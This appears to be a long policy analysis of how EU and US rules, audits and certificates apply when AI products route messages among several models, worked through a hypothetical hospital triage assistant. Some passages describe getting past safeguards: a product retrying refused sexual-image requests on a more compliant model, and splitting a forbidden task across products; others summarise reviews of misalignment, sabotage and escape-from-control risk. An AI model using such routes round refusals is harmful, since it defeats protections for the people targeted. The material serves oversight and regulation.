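| August 2, 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026 |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

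If the triage assistant is also a medical device, it belongs to both high-risk groups. The amendments require it to follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, but they do not make clear which date applies, though on a literal reading it is the earlier one.

A supplier that starts selling the assistant before the rules apply can keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If the supplier replaced model B in 2028, the assistant would have to comply in full. This gives suppliers a reason to keep old models, although the models' developers will eventually withdraw them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

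Suppliers also lack most of the technical standards they were supposed to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out.

### Which changes need a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. Providers of emergency triage systems do the assessment themselves, but a medical device usually needs an outside body to assess it. After a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment.

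Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system is on sale, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the first assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. The technical documentation must describe those changes in detail and explain how the system will be kept compliant, so it serves a similar purpose to a PCCP in the United States.

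Applied to the hospital's assistant, these rules probably work as follows:

| Event | New assessment? | How clear is the law? |
|---|---|---|
| The router sends a message to B | No | Clear, because the system hasn't changed |
| The router learns within documented limits | No | Fairly clear from Article 43(4) |
| The supplier raises the threshold, as planned | No | Fairly clear from the definition |
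| The supplier raises the threshold without a plan | Depends on the effect | Unsettled |
| The supplier replaces B without a plan | Probably | Unsettled if the new B is at least as good |
| The supplier replaces B with a version named in the plan | Probably not | Unsettled, because no guidance covers it |

Whether an unplanned threshold change affects compliance depends largely on what the supplier promised. The Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its accuracy. Tuesday's change raises the assistant's failure rate from 1.92% to 2.12%. If the instructions declare a failure rate of at most 2%, the declaration is no longer true and the change clearly affects compliance. If they declare at most 2.5%, the supplier can argue that nothing relevant has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that providers can choose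 strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A supplier could therefore gain room for later changes by promising less, though hospitals might then prefer a competitor that promises more.

If most of the rerouted messages came from people writing in Portuguese, their failure rate could change a lot while the average changed little. CERRE suggests that guidance should treat a significant effect on performance, bias or robustness as a sign that a change affects compliance.

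CERRE discusses two close parallels in recruitment software. In one, an employer lowers the cut-off for shortlisting candidates, and in the other, a vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model. CERRE doesn't treat either change as always substantial. Lowering the cut-off may change the system's risks even if the code and training data stay the same. If the hospital raised the threshold itself and the change was substantial, it would become the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties.

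It is also unclear whether an improvement can be a substantial modification. Recital 128 of the Act refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new software architecture, and a better model B would affect the assistant's accuracy. But the Act borrows the concept from EU product law, where the test in the Commission's Blue Guide is whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. The Blue Guide's test makes more sense, since the broader reading would discourage suppliers from fixing faults. Even so, the supplier can't know that the new B is better until it has retested B's route and the handovers.

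A full reassessment doesn't necessarily require repeating every test. CERRE explains that the Blue Guide lets manufacturers reuse tests of anything the modification doesn't affect. In the hospital's safety case, replacing B would mean repeating 1,400 tests and keeping the other 5,000.

Suppliers often test a new model by routing a random share of users to it, which changes the router. CERRE points out that this could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A separate procedure allows such tests for high-risk systems before release, but it requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A supplier that quietly sent 5% of patients' messages to a new model would be taking a legal risk.

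The Act has no explicit rule for small changes that add up, such as when a supplier raises the threshold ten times with an insignificant effect each time. CERRE suggests periodically reviewing whether successive updates together amount to a substantial modification, but argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rules. Microsoft, which sells a router, was among the companies that supported or contributed to CERRE's series, though CERRE says its members bear no responsibility for the content. Periodic reviews would make the rules stricter, so the proposal is hard to dismiss as an industry position.

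*Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, concludes that it isn't clear how the assessment requirements of the AI Act and the EU's medical device law apply to devices that keep learning. A supplier might be free to let its router keep learning under one law but need approval under the other.

### Documentation, logs and monitoring

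The supplier must record a router change even when it needs no new assessment. The supplier must keep the technical documentation up to date, and it must describe how the system's components fit together, how the supplier uses models from other companies, and the relevant changes over the product's life.

High-risk systems must also log events automatically, partly to help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. The Act doesn't generally require the log to name the model that answered. But a routed product's log probably can't serve that purpose unless it records the versions of the router and the model.

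The supplier and the hospital must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. At 10,000 conversations a month, six months of logs cover 60,000 conversations, a fifth of what the hospital would need to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 lead to a death. The legal minimum is therefore too short for studying the rarest and worst harms.

Providers also have to monitor their systems after sale and analyse how they perform. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2, 2027. The template could include separate results for each route, which would probably help routed products more than any other item in it.

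### Ordinary chatbots

Most routed products that people use are general chatbots, which aren't high-risk unless someone gives them a high-risk purpose. They have no conformity assessment to repeat when the router changes. CERRE makes the same point about general-purpose systems, which have no assessed baseline to compare a modified version against.

A supplier can't avoid the high-risk rules by presenting its pool of models as a set of separate general-purpose systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification extend to interconnected systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

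One of the new bans also applies to chatbots. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not offer a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Suppose a chatbot's main image model refuses such requests, but the product treats each refusal as an error and tries another model that complies. The product could then be illegal even though its main model is well protected, because the ban applies to the whole system.

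### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a model provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects such a change if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as training the original did.

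If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a substitute. According to the law firm Freshfields, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (in practice, the most capable ones) and a third of 10²³ for the others.

Retuning a router doesn't come close to either figure. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Retraining a router with a billion parameters on a billion tokens would therefore take

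6 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The lower substitute threshold is more than 5,000 times as high. More fundamentally, retraining the router does not modify any general-purpose model in the pool.

The same change can matter under the rules for systems but not under the rules for models. If the supplier fine-tuned B on patients' messages, it would almost certainly stay below the threshold for becoming a model provider. But it would have changed the assistant's pool, which could be a substantial modification of the system. The model rules give the original developer even more freedom. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that a developer's later work on its own model is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. B's developer could therefore retrain it so heavily that the hospital's old test results no longer applied, and B would still legally be the same model.

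The Commission's documents present the threshold differently. Its *General FAQ* treats the one-third figure as the rule, while Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) emphasises that it is only an "indicative criterion" and that other factors could make a change significant. Orrick adds that the guidelines don't settle whether repeated modifications count together. For example, four rounds of fine-tuning, each using 10% of the original computing power, would exceed a third in total, though no single round would.

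### Routers as safeguards in the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its safety chapter applies to these models "and not AI systems". Under the chapter, developers should still consider the software around a model when they assess the model's risks, because that software affects how well safeguards work.

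This makes a safety router relevant to the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories maintain safeguards throughout a model's life and give the AI Office a Model Report before release, which they later update. If the report relies on a classifier that moves dangerous requests to a weaker model, loosening the classifier could undermine the report's conclusion that the risk is acceptable, and the developer would then have to update the report. Anthropic, which signed the Code, made such a change in August 2026, when it cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% with the stated aim of no longer blocking harmless questions. Whether it needed to update its report depends on how much the change increased the risk.

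The Code would probably not require OpenAI to do anything if it sent more ordinary questions to a cheaper model just to save money, because the most dangerous things its main model can do would stay the same.

The Code also makes it easier to add a new version to the pool. Developers normally need outside evaluators, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. This compares only the two models, so it doesn't show that the new one works equally well with an old router or can take over another model's conversations. Following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, because only harmonised standards can create one.

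### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

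Retuning a router doesn't modify a frontier model, so it doesn't seem to require a new transparency report. Large developers also have considerable discretion, because each must explain in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could choose to treat a major change to its safety classifiers as enough, but the law doesn't clearly require this.

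The duty to follow the framework is stricter. If a large developer promises in its framework that a classifier will keep dangerous biology requests away from its strongest model, switching it off would break that promise and could lead to a fine of up to $1 million. The developer could revise the framework instead, but it would have to publish a material change within 30 days and give its reasons. A developer that promised only "appropriate safeguards" would have much more freedom.

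New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It places duties on large developers of frontier models, including reporting safety incidents within 72 hours. As amended, it closely follows California's law, so retuning a router would probably have the same legal consequences in both states.

Neither law would help the hospital much. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An assistant that marks urgent messages as routine harms patients one at a time. If B is a small model, it may also be below the computing threshold, and the laws would then cover the model that handles the hard messages but not B, which makes most of the mistakes.

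### Bills before Congress

Several bills in the US Congress would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the news site Transformer compares three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

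On this description, the MONITOR Act requires approval for a model's release. If the final text kept to that, a company could get approval for a model with strict safety routing and loosen the routing a month later without applying again. Congress could prevent this by making approval conditional on keeping the safeguards that the regulator examined. The regulator would then have to decide which router changes were too small to matter, which the EU has yet to do.

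### The case for regulating models

The main argument for regulating models is that dangerous abilities come from the model. Claude Fable 5, for example, has the same underlying hacking ability as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards limit how much of that ability the public can use. Someone who stole the model's weights would have the model without those safeguards, so a certificate for Fable 5 would not indicate what the thief could do. A regulator that examined only products might also miss the risks of a model that its developer uses internally and never sells.

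There are also far fewer frontier developers than products, so a regulator can examine one model in depth instead of thousands of applications, and can find faults too rare to notice in any single product. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10 million queries. The hospital, with 10,000 messages a month, would wait about 83 years on average to see one. A thousand similar products would together average one a month, but nobody would notice the pattern unless someone combined their reports.

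Thresholds based on computing power also help, because before training starts a developer knows roughly how much it will use, but can't foresee every product that will contain the model.

### The case for regulating products

Users always use a model together with a prompt, tools and safeguards, and in a routed product the router determines which model they get. In Anthropic's tests, the website's system prompt affected Fable 5's harmful responses more than switching between models did, so a regulator that looked only at the model would have missed the more important factor.

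Model-level rules also miss failures that no single model produces. The hospital's assistant can mark a chest complaint as routine after a handover, even though models A and B would each have recognised it as urgent alone. Both models could still pass every test a model regulator set. A router can also make a product more capable than any model in its pool, but several models below a computing threshold don't count as a frontier model when a company combines them.

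Product rules work less well for a general chatbot, which has no single purpose to test it against. Classifying every chatbot as high-risk would not solve this in practice, because the provider would still have to decide which of millions of uses to test.

Both approaches could miss some harms. An attacker can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and send them to products from different companies. Each model may be safe enough on its own, and each product may handle its piece correctly. Detecting the attack would require companies to share information about suspicious users, which neither a model test nor a product certificate provides.

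For most other harms, the two kinds of rule complement each other, and the EU is right to have both. The main gap in its rules concerns general chatbots. The model rules cover a chatbot's router only if it affects a serious risk, and the high-risk rules don't apply. Lawmakers could narrow this gap without assessing every chatbot like a medical device. They could require developers of frontier models to publish safety results for their own chatbots with routing turned on, and to repeat the affected tests after a major change to the router or the pool of models. Anthropic already runs some of these tests voluntarily.

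## What audits and certificates attest, and when they should lapse

A supplier can pay for an audit or a certificate even where no law requires an assessment, as with most chatbots. The available schemes cover very different things. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how a company manages its AI work. The AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls, such as security testing, that auditors can check. AIUC-1 is a standard for individual AI agents. A few outside reviewers also assess frontier developers' claims about the safety of their models.

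Suppose that the supplier of the hospital's triage assistant held all four kinds of assessment, then raised the router's threshold on Tuesday and replaced model B on Wednesday:

| Scheme | What it examines | After the router change | After the pool change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system | Still valid, if the company followed its own procedures | Still valid, on the same condition |
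| AI Controls Matrix | A company's controls | Probably unaffected | May trigger an audit |
| AIUC-1 | One agent, as configured | Calls for targeted retesting | Calls for targeted retesting |
| Review of a developer's safety claims | The argument that named models pose little risk | Unaffected, unless the argument relies on the router | Doesn't cover the new model |

### Companies, controls and agents

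An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier checks whether the supplier has sound procedures, such as those for approving changes. The hospital can therefore learn very little from the certificate about how B sorts messages. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) state that certification does not guarantee the safety, legality or performance of any specific AI system.

The AI Controls Matrix covers change more fully. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to confirm that a company gets an independent assessment at least once a year and that its policies name events that trigger an audit, such as model updates, retraining or a shift in use. Wednesday's new B fits that list. Tuesday's threshold change doesn't clearly fit, because nobody updated or retrained a model, though a careful auditor could still count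 it as significant. Even then, the auditor would look for evidence that the supplier had tested the change, but wouldn't measure the assistant's failure rate.

AIUC-1 comes closest to what the hospital needs because it applies to an identified agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) describes the certification process in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. Accredited outside auditors assess the agent's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC also wrote the standard and discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance.

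In the same document, AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess an AI system after certain changes, including changes to the model version, routing, prompts or guardrails. It prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the institution can show which parts the change leaves untouched. AIUC's example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund shows how this could work. If software outside the model caps the size of refunds, the cap works whichever model the router picks. But a test of whether the agent attempts unauthorised actions has to be repeated for a new model.

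According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells customer-service agents, the certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical testing at least every three months. Three months is a long gap between tests for a routed product. Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's safeguards or fallback at least three times in the nine weeks after its launch, all of which could have fallen between two tests.

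### METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes outside checks of safety claims, and the evaluation group METR already does some of this work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, during a stated four-week window.

METR later reviewed parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In one section, Anthropic uses eight numbered claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment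 training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

That October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they examined the argument without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

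For a November review, METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access mattered.

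Anthropic's report covers its models as of July 15, but Opus 5 came out nine days later and had joined Fable 5's pool by August 7. So by the time METR published its two reviews, customers couldn't assume that either one covered the whole pool. Changes to the classifiers that block actions inside Anthropic could matter more than a router change in Claude's apps, because Anthropic argues that misalignment is less likely to cause catastrophic harm in outside use than in its own internal use.

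METR (2026) reviewed two versions of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 and promised an updated review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing such claims is premature. Companies don't yet make standardised claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The hospital's problem is easier because clinicians can test whether B fails in at most 5% of the conversations it handles alone.

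### A certification scheme from Milan

A language model can meet the same requirement in several ways, which makes it hard to certify with a fixed checklist. Suppose someone asks an application for a cloud configuration that keeps a service running when a server fails. One good answer is to run several copies of the service, in which case the certifier should check how the configuration divides traffic among them. Another is to use an automatic load balancer, in which case the certifier should check its minimum and maximum number of servers.

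In *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues propose that a certification authority draw up a map of all acceptable behaviours (formally, a hypergraph). Each step on the map is a test or an inspection, and its result determines which one comes next. The map can cover the model's training, its adaptation to the task, its answers, and what the application produces from them. An accredited laboratory works through the map and removes the steps that failed or that it never reached. If at least one complete path remains, the authority issues a certificate containing the original map and the verified behaviours.

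The researchers, based mainly at the University of Milan, tried the scheme on an application that checks the security of cloud systems. They tested its three parts separately:

| Part of the application | Property tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends which checks to run | Ignores the order in which the prompt lists the checks | Average bias from 0.52 to 0.76, depending on the model |
| Explains the results | Readable for someone in the last year of school | Failed at all four levels of prompt detail |
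| Writes deployment files | Includes three security settings | CodeLlama passed at two of four levels of prompt detail, Qwen3-Coder at all four |

The bias is the share of recommendations that changed when the researchers shuffled the list. Gemma, the smallest of the four models, had the least bias. If the authority accepted a bias of up to 0.6, the application would earn a certificate only with Gemma, so changing the pool of models can reverse the result.

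The rule for passing the third part is too weak for a product like the hospital's, because a buyer needs to know how often a model fails to produce a secure file. The application passed if at least one of ten generated files was secure. At one level of prompt detail, CodeLlama passed with exactly one, so a product that used the first file it received would be insecure about nine times in ten.

Bena and colleagues leave the rules for a certificate's life cycle to future work. They also didn't test a router, although one would fit the scheme naturally, since its choice could determine which model's tests come next. The larger obstacle is that the authority has to write out every acceptable behaviour by hand, which would be a huge task for an assistant that reads whatever patients type.

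### Choosing models by their compliance scores

Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, calls it a "compliance fiction" to assume that a system stays compliant after someone has assessed it once. Dussert's open-source software, govllm, instead scores a product's answers while people use it and routes by the results. Other language models act as judges, each scoring an answer on criteria such as transparency and data privacy. The overall score is

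S = Σ w(i) × s(i)

where s(i) is the score on criterion i, from 0 to 1, and w(i) is that criterion's weight. The router can then favour the model with the best accumulated score for the task. It excludes any model that falls below the minimum on even one criterion, however high its total. A person must approve each model before it goes into production, and the software suspends a model whose scores drop too far.

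At the hospital, this would make pool changes automatic. If govllm suspended B overnight, A might be answering messages that would have gone to B by morning, so a certificate would need evidence of how A handles them.

Dussert's experiments mainly tested the judges. These were four small models that answered yes/no questions about 49 annotated cases, with the questions in three different orders. On average, they agreed with the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Changing the order of the questions lowered the best judge's agreement on data privacy by 25 percentage points.

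Giving each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised the overall figure to 72.6%. That figure is probably too high, because Dussert chose the judges using the same 49 cases. With about ten cases per criterion, the margin of error on each is 15 to 30 points. Larger judges may do much better. Dussert has not yet validated the drift detection on production data, or a routing rule that favours models whose scores are improving. Measuring compliance continuously is a good idea, but judges this unreliable shouldn't decide which model answers a patient.

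### A certificate for the triage assistant

None of these schemes would give the hospital a document that states how much traffic B may receive or what happens when the supplier replaces it. AIUC suggests that an assurance record should list the configuration, the approved limits of use, the date and scope of testing, open findings, monitoring duties and the events that require reassessment. Combined with the invented figures from the hospital's safety case, that could produce a one-page certificate like this:

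| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Sorting messages that patients send through this hospital's website as emergency, same-day or routine |
| Claim | The assistant marks an urgent message as routine in fewer than 1% of conversations |
| Pool | Models A and B at Monday's versions, with that day's prompts, tools and settings |
| Router | Monday's version, with a threshold of 0.5 and the fixed rule for messages about the chest, breathing or an overdose |
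| Permitted traffic | B finishes at most 12% of conversations; A finishes the rest; nurses sort every message when A is down |
| Evidence for A alone | 12 failures in 5,000 tests |
| Evidence for B alone | 36 failures in 1,000 tests |
| Evidence for handovers from A to B | 12 failures in 400 tests |
| Evidence for the fallback | Monthly drills with A turned off |
| Changes allowed without review | Any threshold from 0.4 to 0.5; router updates that send at least 99.9% of 30,000 archived messages to the same model as the certified router does |
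| Changes that need new tests first | New B: 1,400 tests. New A: 5,400 tests and a month's trial of the router. |
| Monitoring limits | B's monthly share above 12%; 24 or more failures in a monthly check of 400 of B's answers; any answer from an unlisted model version |
| After a breach | Nurses take over the affected route until the certifier has reviewed it |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when a developer withdraws A or B |

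The limit on B's share comes from the evidence on failure rates, which are at most 0.4% for A and at most 5% for conversations that finish with B. At those maximum rates, the product's failure rate reaches 1.0% when B finishes 13% of conversations. A 12% share keeps it slightly below 1.0%.

Lowering the threshold needs no review because it only moves messages from B to A, which fails on them much less often. For router updates, the hospital can calculate the worst case. If an update moves 0.1% of messages and the assistant fails on every one, the failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points. The upper limit of the hospital's best estimate is 0.75%, so the claim would still hold. As in the sample FDA plan, the supplier must compare each update with the certified version, not with the previous update.

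### How soon monitoring detects a change

The monitoring limits play the same role as safety performance indicators in UL 4600, and they protect patients only if the hospital notices a breach soon enough. Suppose a rate rises from p₀ to p₁. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% two-sided test, the number of observations needed is about

n = (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

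If B's share of traffic rises from 10% to 12%, detecting the change takes about 1,850 queries. A product with 10,000 queries a day reaches that number in less than five hours, while the hospital, with 10,000 a month, would need almost six days. Counting queries takes little work because nobody has to read the answers.

Detecting a rise in B's failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 1,000 labelled answers. In the product with 10,000 queries a day, B gives 1,000 answers daily, but clinicians might have time to label only 50. Detection would then take 20 days, during which B would answer 20,000 messages and make about 200 more mistakes than at the 1% rate. In the formula, the 1% is a known limit. If it were instead estimated from a sample of the same size, each sample would need about 2,300 labelled answers.

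Using AI judges instead of clinicians may not help much. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 70% of failures and 70% of acceptable answers. When the true failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the share of answers the judge flags rises only from 30.4% to 30.8%. Detecting that increase takes about 104,000 answers, and a slight change in the judge's accuracy could produce the same increase.

The 5% false-alarm rate applies only if the hospital tests once, at a sample size it chose in advance. Staff will probably rerun the test every few days as labels come in, and raise the alarm the first time the result is significant. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is about 19% with 10 evenly spaced tests and about 32% with 50.

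With a sequential test, the hospital can check the results as often as it likes. The hospital keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 0.02 / 0.01 = 2 for each failure and by 0.98 / 0.99 ≈ 0.99 for each correct answer, and raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. As long as the true failure rate is 1%, the expected score stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the rate is 2% from the start, the alarm goes off after about 800 answers on average.

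This test is slow to respond if B gets worse only after a long good period. After 2,000 answers at a failure rate of 1%, the score will typically have fallen to about 0.002, and it would need roughly 1,600 more answers at the higher rate to climb back to 1. The hospital can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls lower, a method called a CUSUM chart. The test then loses its 5% guarantee, because a chart that runs for long enough will eventually give a false alarm. The hospital would have to set the alarm level according to how often it can tolerate false alarms.

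### Whether certificates would lapse constantly

A supplier could object that a certificate this specific would rarely be valid. Companies change their routers and model pools every few weeks, and a hospital that receives lapse notices every month may stop reading them. Certifying the supplier's procedures instead would avoid the problem, and that certificate might last for years.

A certifier can approve bounded changes in advance, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans. Fable 5's first nine weeks suggest that this would keep many certificates from lapsing, but not all. Anthropic planned from the start to loosen the biology classifier, so a certificate could have listed that change with a limit on its effects. It could also have covered the standing rule that the newest Opus model answers flagged requests, provided Anthropic tested each new model first. But a plan could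 not have included the visible fallback for AI development, because Anthropic introduced it in response to criticism after launch.

A lapse need not affect the whole certificate. If the supplier replaced B every two months, repeating all 6,400 tests each time would take 38,400 tests a year. Repeating only those for B and for handovers would take 8,400. At a minute per test, this would reduce clinicians' time from 640 hours a year to 140. While the tests run, the supplier can keep the old B in service, or nurses can sort B's messages, which come to about 37 a day.

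Suppliers seeking approval in advance will ask for wide bounds, which are fairly safe for a threshold but not for a model that doesn't exist yet. The certifier should insist on seeing a new model's test results before the model answers any patients.

These lapse rules work only if the hospital learns of each change, so a certifier should not issue the certificate without a log of the model and version that produced each answer.
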